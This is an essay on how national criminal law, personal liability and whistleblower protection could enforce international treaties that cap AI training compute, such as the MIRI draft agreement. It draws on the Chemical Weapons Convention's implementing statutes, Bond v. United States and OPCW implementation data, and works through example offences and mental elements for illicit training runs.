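# National criminal law, personal liability and whistleblower rewards in the enforcement of AI treaties

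## Why a treaty on AI needs laws that bind people and firms

Researchers worried about artificial intelligence (AI) have drafted treaties that would stop anyone from building systems far more capable than humans, and some governments have begun to ask for milder binding international rules. No treaty that limits the training of AI is yet in force. Such a treaty would be an agreement between states, but private companies and their employees do most of the work it would restrict, which is an old problem in arms control. National law therefore has to bind those companies and people. It can make violations crimes, let prosecutors charge the firms and people responsible, and protect or pay insiders who report what they have seen. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has banned chemical weapons since 1997, already obliges its members to pass such criminal laws.

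### State duties and personal duties

Suppose a treaty forbids training AI models above a certain size, and a company in a member state trains one anyway. Normally the company has not broken the treaty, because only the state accepted it and has obligations under it. If the state promised to prevent such training on its territory and made no effort to do so, the other members have a complaint against the state, and they can protest, ask for an inspection or impose sanctions. But they cannot fine the company or imprison its chief engineer.

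Countries differ in how they bring treaties into their own law. In the United Kingdom, a treaty changes nobody's duties at home until Parliament legislates, while Dutch courts can apply some treaty provisions directly. The difference matters less for criminal punishment, because criminal courts in most countries will convict only under a law that defined the offence and set a penalty before the accused acted. A treaty clause of the form "each Party shall prohibit" does not define an offence or set a penalty. It requires each Party (a state that has accepted the treaty) to pass a law that does, which lawyers call implementing legislation.

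### What the draft treaties would limit

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during a training run until the model does its task well. Developers measure the size of a training run by the number of arithmetic operations it takes (floating-point operations, or FLOP). They use specialised AI chips such as Nvidia's H100, which can perform 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision. The total for a run is the number of chips, times the operations each performs per second, times the seconds the run lasts.

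*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed proposal to cap such totals, with fifteen articles and a commentary. Four members of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote it in November 2025. MIRI is a Californian non-profit which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe. The four would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it, so they chose to limit the number of operations, which is easier to define and measure. A limit on operations also suits criminal law because an engineer can work out the total before starting the run.

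The United States and China would lead the coalition of Parties and would at first be the only members of its Executive Council, which would decide by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the Council would coordinate monitoring, maintain the technical definitions and propose changes to them. Its Director-General could change the limits immediately if delay posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Council approved it.

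The draft sets two main limits on training. Anyone may train below 10^22 FLOP, the Monitored Threshold, without asking permission. The draft prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP, the Strict Threshold, apart from special exemptions for activities such as medical technology. For runs between these limits, the Party must report the run in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China, physically present at the facility, must approve it in writing. A lower ceiling of 10^23 FLOP applies to post-training, which includes any further training of models older than the agreement.

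These limits lie well below what companies already do. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models exceeded 10^24 by mid-2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models had passed 10^25 by 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4. Enacting the Strict Threshold would therefore ask a lot of a legislature, because the statute would make the ordinary business of several large companies a crime.

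The draft also controls hardware. It defines a covered chip cluster as any set of AI chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. MIRI compares that to the cluster of a well-funded university lab. Each Party must ensure that every covered cluster on its territory sits in a declared facility, open to monitoring. The figure of 16 follows from the training limits. Running at 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate they reach the Monitored Threshold in about a week, so the owner of a small, lawful set of chips could exceed it fairly easily. Reaching the Strict Threshold would take two years.

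Caps on computation become less effective as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year, so after four years a developer could match today's result with about one eightieth of the computation. The draft therefore also restricts research on more efficient training methods for general-purpose AI, on training spread across many sites to escape monitoring, and on better AI chips and ways of making them. The Technical Body would decide which of this research Parties must monitor and which they must ban. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted.

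All these duties fall on states. In the article on training, each Party promises both to stay below the limits itself and "to not permit any entity within its jurisdiction" to exceed them. The draft largely lets each Party decide how to do this, although it does call for national penalties for restricted research and protection for whistleblowers, the insiders who report violations. The commentary cites American statutes as precedents, namely the 1998 act that carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention and the amendments to the Clean Air Act that banned ozone-depleting substances after the Montreal Protocol. A footnote suggests that Parties might explore a more direct route by extending crimes against humanity, which the International Criminal Court can try, to cover a researcher who deliberately sets out to build superintelligence. The articles themselves do not include this idea.

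Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had earlier proposed a similar treaty. Its "Moratorium Threshold" was also set at 10^24 FLOP, although Miotti counted 32-bit operations where the MIRI draft counts 16-bit equivalents. Above a "Danger Threshold" of 10^21 FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as outside audits. Each Party would prohibit civilian and military systems above the cap, take "appropriate measures" to enforce the treaty, and regulate the developers under its jurisdiction. The text defines no offences or penalties, but it does require protection for whistleblowers, whether they report to the state where the dangerous work takes place or to a trusted international body. The second option matters a great deal when the state itself is breaking the treaty. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent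 AI While We Still Can*, was still urging governments to act before another warning shot.

### From promise to penalty

Between a treaty duty and a punished offender lie several steps, and a failure at any of them stops the rest.

1. The Party accepts a treaty duty to prohibit certain conduct.
2. Its legislature passes a statute that binds the people and firms under its jurisdiction.
3. The statute defines an offence: which act is criminal, and what the accused must have known or intended.
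4. Someone detects the act, perhaps an inspector, a customs officer or an employee.
5. A prosecutor brings a case, with enough evidence and with the accused within reach.
6. A court imposes a penalty heavy enough that the next firm takes notice.

Even an excellent statute can produce no convictions if nobody inspects firms' warehouses. Inspection alone is not enough either, because a country that catches a firm in the act may have to let it go if the legislature has not defined the offence.

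### Three kinds of violator

Where the chain breaks depends on who is breaking the rules. It works best against a private party that hides from its own government, since that government also wants the treaty's rules followed. Scher and colleagues list the tools the government would have: compulsory reporting of chip clusters, sales records, interviews with people who build data centres and, where it suspects smuggling or concealment, the police. The main difficulty is detection, which depends on the size of the cluster. The table shows their rough judgments on detection and the time each cluster would need to reach the two thresholds. The times start from their assumptions for 16 chips and assume that speed rises in proportion to the number of chips. Real clusters gain somewhat less speed than that as they grow.

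| H100 chips | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | possibly quite difficult |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | difficulty rises below this size |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | unclear |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | probably fairly easy |

A cluster of 1,000 chips could exceed the Strict Threshold in under two weeks, and the draft leaves open whether anyone would find it. Intelligence services can probably locate sites of around 10,000 chips. For smaller sites, the draft relies on domestic authorities working with inspectors, and an employee who reports the site could save them a long search.

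Even a flawless statute will not lead to prosecution if the government tolerates the firm's conduct. It knows about the training run, or could easily find out, but does nothing, perhaps because the firm is a national champion or supplies the army. Under the MIRI draft, a Party that discovers a run above the limits must report it to the Technical Body and halt it. Deliberate inaction would therefore put the government itself in breach, and the issue would become one between states. An insider who reports only to the home authorities achieves little in such a case, because they already know.

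The third possible violator is the government, training AI in secret in its own facilities or through a contractor. No prosecutor is likely to bring that case. Scher and colleagues see two main threats to the agreement: covert state-backed projects and countries that stay outside it. They concede that consolidating chips may give too little assurance if a country can undermine its own search for them. Their remedies are the traditional ones between states: a demand for clarification within five days, an inspection of the suspected site, sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military action against the facility.

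Under the current draft, an inspection needs the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, which the draft provides for, or on forcible measures, which the Council reviews but need not approve beforehand. Criminal law has almost no role against a government that blocks an inspection, but a whistleblower might still have one if there were somewhere safe to report.

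### AI agreements as of December 2026

No international agreement in force caps the size of a training run. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for their proposed agreement does not exist. The texts that governments and companies signed in the autumn of 2026 are much weaker.

In September six AI firms joined President Trump in a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) described the agreement as mainly self-regulation. The same month, leaders of more than 20 countries urged binding safety measures for advanced AI. Their proposals included mandatory testing and possibly a UN-backed institution (The Jakarta Post, *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens*, 2026). The United States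 and China did not take part (The Hague Insider, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI*, 2026). The MIRI draft has no Executive Council without those two countries.

The Paris Call followed on 9 November. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The developers promise to disclose known risks and to build mechanisms that can shut a model down, including during training. The signatories also commit to establishing a common framework for evaluating and managing risks. But the declaration sets no common risk limits, deadlines or penalties, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's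 Paris Call*. The complaint is fair as far as criminal enforcement is concerned. Companies signed the text directly, which no arms-control treaty requires them to do, but a prosecutor cannot charge anyone for breaking a political declaration. The governments also committed to offering whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, free from fear of retaliation, but each government still has to provide that protection through its own law.

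Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026). The next day he told the Security Council that the companies that build AI must also be held accountable, as makers in aviation, medicine and nuclear energy already are (Xinhua, *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*, 2026). Neither report mentions a cap on training. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will inherit the deadline (allAfrica, *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework*, 2026).

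Countries can adopt national measures before they agree on a treaty. In the path to adoption that MIRI outlines, the United States and China first track AI hardware and research within their own borders, and later negotiate verifiable limits on training.

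## How the Chemical Weapons Convention became national criminal law

Most national laws against chemical weapons came after the Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in January 1993 and which entered into force in April 1997. Article I forbids each Party to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, or to help anyone else do so. Article VII obliges each Party to impose the same prohibitions on people and firms.

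### What Article VII requires

Each Party must adopt the measures it needs to carry out the Convention, "in accordance with its constitutional processes". It may therefore use an act of parliament, a decree or an amendment to its penal code.

Each Party must prohibit natural and legal persons (people, and bodies such as companies) from any activity that the Convention prohibits to a Party, and it must enact penal legislation against such activity. This applies on its territory and anywhere else under its jurisdiction. The negotiators did not need a separate list of crimes, because the list of things that states may not do also applies to individuals. For example, a government that has promised not to make sarin must have a law under which it can prosecute a chemist who makes it in a rented garage.

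The Party must also not permit prohibited activity in any place under its control, which can include occupied land where its ordinary laws may not apply. It must also extend its penal legislation to its own nationals wherever they act. Without this extraterritorial jurisdiction, a citizen could fly to one of the few states outside the Convention and make chemical weapons there. The duty to cover acts abroad applies only to natural persons, so a Party may leave its companies' conduct abroad unpunished.

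Article VII requires parties to give each other "the appropriate form of legal assistance", such as collecting evidence, but this phrase is vague. Unlike treaties on torture and aircraft hijacking, the article does not require a state that finds a suspect on its territory to either prosecute or extradite them.

Each Party must also name a National Authority, the office that deals with other Parties and with the treaty body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Parties must inform the OPCW of the laws and administrative measures they have adopted. *Information About the Convention*, from India's National Authority (NACWC), describes Article VII as a duty to criminalise the Convention's prohibitions in national law.

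Article VII sets no minimum sentence and specifies no mental element (what the accused must have known or intended). So two Parties can comply in full and still treat the same act quite differently, as the American and British statutes show.

### The American statute

Congress passed the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* that October, about eighteen months after the Convention entered into force. The Act's criminal provisions now form a chapter of the federal criminal code, *Chemical Weapons* (U.S. Code). Section 229 makes it a crime for any person, including a corporation, to knowingly develop, produce, acquire, transfer, receive, stockpile, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to threaten to use one. Assisting, attempting and conspiring are also crimes.

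The Convention's prohibitions depend mostly on its definition of a chemical weapon. A toxic chemical is one that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm to humans or animals through its action on life processes. It counts as a weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity are consistent with that purpose. The permitted purposes are peaceful ones such as industry, research and medicine; protection against chemical weapons; military uses that do not depend on toxicity; and law enforcement, including riot control and executions. Under this test, which lawyers call the general purpose criterion, a drum of chlorine that is lawful at a waterworks becomes a chemical weapon if its holder intends to gas a crowd with it.

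The exemptions are narrow. Government agencies and authorised persons may hold chemical weapons awaiting destruction, and in an emergency an otherwise innocent person may handle one to seize or destroy it. A separate clause exempts pepper spray and similar devices for self-defence.

Congress claimed broader jurisdiction than Article VII requires. The law covers acts in the United States and acts by Americans anywhere, but it also covers foreigners abroad who attack Americans or American government property. A court can impose any term of years in prison, but if the crime causes a death, the sentence is life imprisonment or death. Offenders also forfeit property, and the government can seek a civil penalty of up to $100,000 per violation by proving its case on the balance of probabilities. The President can also revoke a violator's right to export goods from the United States, which a chemical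 manufacturer might fear more than the civil penalty.

A second part of the Act deals with ordinary chemical companies. The Convention lists dangerous substances in three schedules, ranging from Schedule 1 agents such as sarin and VX, which have hardly any peaceful use, to Schedule 3 industrial chemicals such as phosgene. Firms that make, process or trade in chemicals subject to the Convention must keep records and report to the government, which passes the required data to the OPCW. Concentration limits exclude trivial cases, so a mixture with less than 10 per cent of a Schedule 2 chemical, or less than 80 per cent of a Schedule 3 chemical, needs no report.

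International inspectors then check the declarations. The government must ask the site's owner for consent, and the owner may refuse for any reason or none. If the owner refuses a routine inspection, the government can obtain an administrative warrant, which requires no suspicion of wrongdoing. A challenge inspection, which another Party demands because it suspects a violation, requires a criminal search warrant based on probable cause. An FBI agent accompanies every inspection team. Employees of the federal environmental and workplace-safety agencies may not join one, so a company need not fear that a treaty inspection will lead to a pollution case.

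The penalties for inspection and record-keeping violations are much lighter. Under the amounts Congress set in 1998, obstructing an authorised inspection carries a penalty of up to $25,000 for each day it continues, and failing to keep or submit records carries one of up to $5,000. Anyone who commits either violation knowingly also faces up to a year in prison. The Act also protects companies' secrets. An official who wilfully leaks confidential business information faces up to five years in prison, and a company that loses trade secrets through an inspector's misconduct can sue the United States for compensation. AI developers would surely want similar protections before letting Chinese and American inspectors watch a training run.

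Congress also used the Act to take back part of what the United States had promised. The Act lets the President refuse any inspection that could threaten national security, and no sample collected in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad. The Convention allows a Party to shield sensitive equipment during a challenge inspection, but not to turn the inspectors away. A legislature can thus weaken a treaty in the same statute that implements it. Legislatures would be more tempted to do so with an AI treaty, because governments regard the sites that inspectors most need to see as strategic assets.

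### The British statute

Britain passed the *Chemical Weapons Act 1996* before the Convention entered into force. The Act forbids anyone to use, develop, produce, possess or take part in transferring a chemical weapon, or to make military preparations intending to use one. Under the same purpose test, an object is not a chemical weapon if the person intends it only for permitted purposes, and the court must consider types and quantities when judging that intent. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment.

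American prosecutors must prove that the accused acted knowingly. The British Act instead lets a person charged with using, possessing or transferring a chemical weapon escape conviction by proving that they neither knew nor suspected, nor had reason to suspect, that the object was a chemical weapon. Someone who did know also has a defence if they took all reasonable steps to tell the police or the government as soon as they practicably could, which gives anyone who discovers a chemical weapon in their possession a strong reason to report it.

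British law also applies to acts abroad by British nationals and by companies incorporated in the United Kingdom, so it covers the firms that Article VII leaves out. Anyone who wants to make or keep Schedule 1 chemicals needs a government licence, even for research.

### Bond v. United States

The broad American definition was tested in the case of Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania who learned that her close friend Myrlinda Haynes was pregnant by Bond's husband. Bond took an arsenic compound from the chemical company where she worked and ordered another toxic chemical, potassium dichromate, from Amazon. Over several months in 2006 and 2007, she spread them on Haynes's car door, letter box and doorknob at least 24 times, hoping to give her a painful rash. Haynes usually noticed the powder and avoided it, but once she burned her thumb slightly and rinsed it under the tap.

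The local police did little. Postal inspectors eventually installed cameras, and federal prosecutors charged Bond with stealing mail and with two counts of possessing and using a chemical weapon. The chemical weapon charges fitted the wording of section 229, since both chemicals can kill in a large enough dose and Bond's purpose was not peaceful. *Brief for the United States*, by Verrilli, Carlin and colleagues, presented the case to the Supreme Court in those terms, beginning with the statute's list of forbidden acts and its definition of a chemical weapon.

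Bond pleaded guilty but kept her right to appeal, and received six years in prison. The US Constitution gives Congress a limited list of powers and leaves ordinary crime mostly to the states. Bond argued that those powers did not include punishing a local assault. The appeals court rejected this argument, citing *Missouri v. Holland*, a 1920 decision about a treaty on migratory birds. In that case, the Supreme Court had held that if a treaty is valid, Congress may pass the laws needed to carry it out.

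In June 2014 all nine justices agreed that the chemical weapons conviction could not stand. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of them, avoided the constitutional question by reading the statute narrowly. Taken literally, the definition in section 229 would make poisoning a neighbour's goldfish a federal chemical weapons offence. Roberts found the text ambiguous because that breadth was improbable and did not fit the ordinary meaning of "chemical weapon". He therefore applied the presumption that Congress does not mean to take over the states' role in punishing local crime unless it clearly says so, and he found no clear statement in section 229. Roberts wrote that preventing chemical warfare does not require the federal government "to reach into the kitchen cupboard". Pennsylvania had its own laws against assault and harassment, although its prosecutors had declined to charge Bond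 with assault.

Antonin Scalia agreed with the result but thought this reasoning indefensible. He argued that the statute plainly covered what Bond did, and that the majority had made a broad law unintelligible by inventing an exception for minor cases. He would have struck the statute down as applied to Bond. In his view, a treaty lets the President and Senate make a bargain with other countries but gives Congress no new power to legislate at home, so *Missouri v. Holland* was wrong on that point. Clarence Thomas would have limited treaties themselves to dealings with other nations. Samuel Alito reasoned that if the Convention did require the United States to punish conduct like Bond's, it exceeded the treaty power to that extent.

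As Scalia rightly pointed out, the majority's approach has a drawback. Congress had copied the Convention's definition almost word for word, as a conscientious Party would, but the Court declined to apply it as written. Prosecutors now have to judge whether the chemicals and the circumstances are serious enough. Some cases are clear, such as that of Todd Fries, who set off a home-made device that released chlorine gas outside a family's house in Arizona and forced neighbours to evacuate. A federal appeals court upheld his section 229 conviction in 2015. But the statute itself gives little guidance on cases more serious than a burnt thumb and less serious than an evacuated street.

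The problem in Bond v. United States probably wouldn't arise if an American AI statute covered only large training runs. Nobody can exceed 10^24 FLOP with household materials, and state assault laws don't already cover such runs. The companies involved buy chips and sell services across state lines, so Congress could rely on its power over interstate commerce and would not need the treaty power. The risk is greater for minor conduct. A vague offence of advancing AI research, written to catch secret laboratories, might also cover a student who posts a training trick online, and a court could respond as the Roberts majority did in Bond. Congress should therefore state the smallest case it means to punish.

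Other federations face different versions of the problem. In Canada, signing a treaty does not enlarge the federal parliament's powers, but criminal law is already a federal matter. Australia's High Court has given the federal parliament wide authority to pass laws that implement treaties.

### How many Parties have passed the laws

Most Parties found it easier to join the treaty than to enact it. In 2013 they agreed on a minimum set of seven "initial measures" that every Party needs, even one without a chemical industry. A Party's law must define the Convention's terms, control the listed chemicals, prohibit the forbidden activities, set penalties, apply to its nationals abroad, allow the government to issue regulations and establish a National Authority. The OPCW's *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025) gives the number of Parties that had adopted these measures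 by 31 July 2025.

| Regional group | Parties | All seven measures | Some | None, or none reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 52 | 25 | 11 | 16 |
| Asia | 56 | 38 | 11 | 7 |
| Eastern Europe | 23 | 23 | 0 | 0 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 33 | 18 | 11 | 4 |
| Western Europe and others | 29 | 26 | 3 | 0 |
| Total | 193 | 130 | 36 | 27 |

Twenty-eight years after the Convention entered into force, a third of its Parties still lacked complete legislation. The number with all seven measures was 107 in 2013 and has since grown by about two a year. At that pace, the remaining 63 would need more than three decades. By contrast, 192 of the 193 Parties (all except Somalia) have named a National Authority, which a government can do without its parliament.

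Criminal enforcement looks somewhat better than the headline figure, since 150 Parties report full penalties for breaking the basic prohibitions, but only 132 report that their law fully applies to their nationals abroad. Governments report these figures themselves. When a Party does not answer the annual questionnaire, the OPCW generally repeats that Party's earlier entry, and only 9 of the 27 Parties in the last column answered in 2025.

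Some countries have other priorities. In others, an election brings in ministers who have never heard of the Convention, ministries fail to coordinate, or the official responsible for the bill leaves. A few governments have no one with the expertise to write it. The OPCW does not list open resistance among the causes. Of the 27 Parties, 25 have told the OPCW of a draft law, but some drafts have been stuck for years, and the Gambia, Niger and Somalia have abandoned theirs and plan to start again. The OPCW mostly responds with help, such as reviewing drafts and pairing up National Authorities. It once arranged a visit to persuade four key decision-makers from one country.

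It is hard to say how much harm the gaps in national legislation do. China, Germany, India, Japan and the United States, which have very large chemical industries, all have complete legislation. A complete statute also does not show that a government obeys the treaty. Russia is listed as having complete legislation, but British prosecutors have charged Russian military intelligence officers over the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury. Syria has no implementing legislation on record, but a statute would hardly have stopped the former Assad government from gassing its own population.

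The delay between joining a treaty and passing a criminal law to enforce it could matter more for AI than for chemical weapons. Scher and colleagues argue that a halt must extend to all countries, and they expect nearly all to join their proposed coalition. Experience with the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that many would join long before they had a law for prosecuting violators. A firm that wanted to run undeclared chips would have reason to do so in one of those countries, and a few racks of servers are easier to move than a chemical plant. One remedy would be to give countries access to advanced chips only after they have joined the treaty and passed the criminal law.

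### Biological weapons and Resolution 1540

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has a less detailed clause on national implementation than the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its Article IV requires each Party to take any necessary measures to "prohibit and prevent" the forbidden activities on its territory and in places under its jurisdiction or control. It does not mention penal legislation, nationals abroad, a national authority or a duty to report. No organisation comparable to the OPCW exists to count the national laws. Some Parties still passed strong laws. Under Britain's *Biological Weapons Act 1974*, no one may make or keep a biological agent "of a type and in a quantity that has no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes, and the maximum penalty is life imprisonment. Parties are still discussing national implementation, which, according to CBW Events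 (2026), was among the seven topics assigned to the working group that met in Geneva in August 2026.

In April 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 under the part of the UN Charter that lets it bind every member state. The resolution requires all states to adopt and enforce effective laws that prohibit any non-state actor from making, acquiring, possessing, transporting or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The laws must also prohibit attempting, assisting or financing these acts. States must keep account of related materials and control their export, and a committee of the Council collects states' reports. The resolution therefore binds countries such as Egypt and North Korea that never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's Executive Council also addressed the use of chemical weapons by non-state actors in a 2017 decision, and the Director-General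 issues annual notes on counter-terrorism, the latest of which is OPCW (2026).

A similar resolution on AI could cover states that refuse to join a treaty, and it would need no ratification. But it would need the consent of all five permanent members of the Security Council, including the United States and China. It would also have the same limit as Resolution 1540, which defines a non-state actor as one not acting under a state's lawful authority. The new resolution would therefore not cover a laboratory training a model on its government's orders.

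### What an AI treaty could borrow

The Convention's most useful provision to copy is the explicit duty to enact penal legislation and apply it to nationals abroad. In the MIRI draft, Parties promise not to permit excessive training runs, which is closer to Article VII's weaker wording on places under a Party's control. A Party could keep that promise with administrative fines alone, and an engineer who moved abroad to finish a run would escape its penalties. Adding two sentences to the draft would fix both problems.

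The division between grave offences and paperwork offences also works well for AI treaties. It is much easier to prove that a company hid a covered chip cluster than that it carried out an illegal training run, just as a missing declaration is easier to prove than a weapons programme. The American model of modest daily fines, with prison for deliberate concealment, would suit chip declarations, although $25,000 a day would mean little to a company that spends billions on data centres.

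The Convention's central definition does not carry over to AI treaties. Under the chemical ban, purpose decides whether an act is a crime, and quantity is only evidence of purpose. A kilogram of a toxic chemical may be reasonable in a factory but incriminating in a flat. In the main AI drafts, the quantity of computation is itself the violation. Unless a special exemption applies, anyone who trains a model above the Strict Threshold breaks the rule, whether they want to translate poetry or build a superintelligence. Prosecutors would therefore not have to prove what the accused intended, which is the hardest part of a chemical case. But the law would also punish people who meant no harm and miss a dangerous model trained just below the threshold.

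Defining chemical weapons by purpose also helps when technology changes. In November 2019, after the Salisbury attack, the Parties added the Novichok family of nerve agents to Schedule 1, and the change took effect in June 2020. Five years later, only 82 of the 193 Parties had confirmed to the OPCW that the change applied in their national law. The delay weakened licensing and reporting, but it did not legalise Novichoks, because a nerve agent intended for murder was already a chemical weapon under the general purpose criterion, whether or not it was listed.

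A statute built on a FLOP threshold has no such fallback. If the treaty body lowers the limit and a national parliament has not yet acted, a training run between the old and new limits remains legal in that country. Under the MIRI draft, an emergency change can last thirty days without the Executive Council's approval, and few parliaments could amend a criminal statute in that time. Some Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention avoid this problem for the schedules by referring in their statutes directly to the Convention's list. An AI statute could likewise refer to the treaty's current threshold. Developers would then need clear notice of each change before they could fairly face prison for ignoring it, and some constitutions may not let an international body redefine a crime.

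## Defining an illicit training run as a crime

Most serious crimes combine a forbidden act with a mental element, such as a thief's intention to keep what was taken. A legislature that implements an AI treaty has to choose both for each kind of violation and decide whether planning or attempting one is a crime. The MIRI draft describes the forbidden acts in some detail but leaves almost everything else to national law.

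### What the MIRI draft requires Parties to punish

The draft requires penalties for private violators only in Article IX, which says each Party must give a domestic agency the power to "impose penalties to deter domestic researchers and organizations from conducting Restricted Research". Restricted Research is research that Article VIII controls or bans, such as work on more efficient training of general-purpose AI. The penalties must fit the severity of the violation and be strong enough to deter, and each Party must change its statutes as needed. Fines alone could satisfy the clause, although Scher and colleagues comment that penalties may need to be severe. They cite as a precedent the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which punished unauthorised disclosure of nuclear secrets with fines and prison.

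Articles IV and V, on training and chips, specify what Parties must prohibit but contain no penalty clause. Read literally, the draft obliges a Party to punish a researcher who invents a cheaper way to train models, but not a company that trains a prohibited model by well-known methods. An alternative version of the draft, on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same gap, since its penalty duty, in Article IX, also covers only research. The omission looks like an oversight, which negotiators could correct by extending the penalty clause to Articles IV and V.

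### Five offences

The draft's articles describe at least five kinds of conduct that a statute could criminalize. The draft does not specify mental elements, so those in the table are one workable choice.

| Act | Article | Possible mental element |
|---|---|---|
| Training above the Strict Threshold | IV | Knew the run's approximate size, or was reckless about it |
| Training above the Monitored Threshold without approval | IV | As above, and knew or was reckless about the lack of approval |
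| Keeping an undeclared covered chip cluster | V | Knew what chips were there (for prison); none (for a fine) |
| Falsifying a declaration | V | Knew the declaration was false |
| Conducting banned research | VIII | Knew that the authorities had banned that kind of work |

The first two offences depend on what counts as training. Article II includes any computation that optimises a model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. That covers fine-tuning a finished model and large searches for the best settings, but not using a model to answer questions. For a run that needs approval, the prosecutor would have to show that the American and Chinese inspectors had not approved it in writing. Under Article IV of *If Anyone Builds It*, by contrast, thirty days without an answer count as approval unless the treaty body asks for more time. A developer who trains a model after thirty days without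 an answer could therefore be guilty under the first version but not the second. Even an approved developer can break the rules by using a technique not on the treaty body's list of permitted methods, or by continuing after the body orders a pause.

The chip rules create many smaller duties. Each Party must register its covered clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force, update the register every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Broken chips count as working until the treaty body certifies their destruction. An owner could easily break one of these rules by throwing away a faulty server, so a fine makes more sense than prison unless the owner meant to hide something.

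Some countries already punish false declarations. The United States, for example, makes it a crime to knowingly and wilfully make a false statement to the federal government about a matter that affects its decisions. That law might not cover a statement that a company sends only to an international body in another country. A Party can avoid this problem by requiring companies to declare their chips to a national office, which then forwards the information.

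### Two training runs

Engineers estimate the size of a run with a simple formula:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words in the training text. For each token, the model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many operations as the prediction, which brings the total to about six per parameter for each token.

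Suppose a university group trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 1.2 trillion tokens. The run takes 6 × (7 × 10^9) × (1.2 × 10^12), or about 5 × 10^22 FLOP. This is five times the Monitored Threshold and a twentieth of the Strict Threshold, so the run is lawful if the inspectors approve it. If the group trains the model without approval, a prosecutor must prove that the group carried out the run, that the run exceeded 10^22 FLOP, that nobody had approved it, and that the accused knew or disregarded these facts.

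At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 16 H100s would finish this run in about 37 days. A covered cluster must have more capacity than 16 H100s, so the group could commit the training offence without having a cluster it was required to declare. The prosecutor might therefore have no missing declaration to point to, and would depend on the computer logs, the model itself or a group member willing to testify.

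Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The run takes about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, more than six times the Strict Threshold. The inspectors' approval would not make it legal unless the treaty body had granted a special exemption. The prosecutor has to prove only that the company carried out the run, that it passed 10^24 FLOP, and that the accused had the required knowledge of its size. Sixteen H100s would need more than twelve years to complete the run, so the company must have used a covered cluster. Failing to declare that cluster would be a second offence, and probably an easier one to prove.

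The size is also fairly easy to check. Investigators can estimate it in two ways, by applying the formula to the model and its data, and by multiplying the number of chips by their speed and running time. If one estimate were half the other, both would still put the company's run far above the limit. Expert witnesses could reasonably disagree about a run close to the limit. The formula can also overstate a run's size, because some models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses about 37 billion per token, so an investigator who entered the larger number would get an estimate about eighteen times too high. A statute should therefore limit the number of operations actually performed and treat the formula's result only as evidence of that number.

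### What the accused must have known

If the crime required intent to build superintelligence, almost no one could be convicted, since most developers could truthfully say they wanted a better chatbot. If it required no mental element, the university group would be guilty of exceeding the Strict Threshold even when a software fault had made an approved run process the data thirty times. Legislatures often accept such strict liability for fines, but it is hard to justify for prison.

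Requiring knowledge is a reasonable middle course. This usually means knowledge of the facts and not of the law, so the company's chief engineer would be guilty if they knew that the run would take about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, even if they had never read the statute. American courts would probably require at least this much if Congress left the question open. In *Staples v. United States* (1994), the accused owned a rifle that had been modified to fire automatically, and he said he did not know about its automatic capability. The Supreme Court held that prosecutors had to prove he knew, partly because many people own guns innocently and the offence carried up to ten years in prison. Congress could also demand more than knowledge of the facts, as it does in export-control law, where a criminal conviction requires wilfulness.

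If the offence required actual knowledge, senior managers could escape liability by arranging not to know. A recklessness standard would also cover a director who sees that a run may well be over the limit and approves it without asking. The choice of standard would rarely matter for the larger run, because anyone who books a thousand chips for ten weeks will have estimated the computation involved. It might decide the case for runs just above the Monitored Threshold, many of which would take place in small laboratories.

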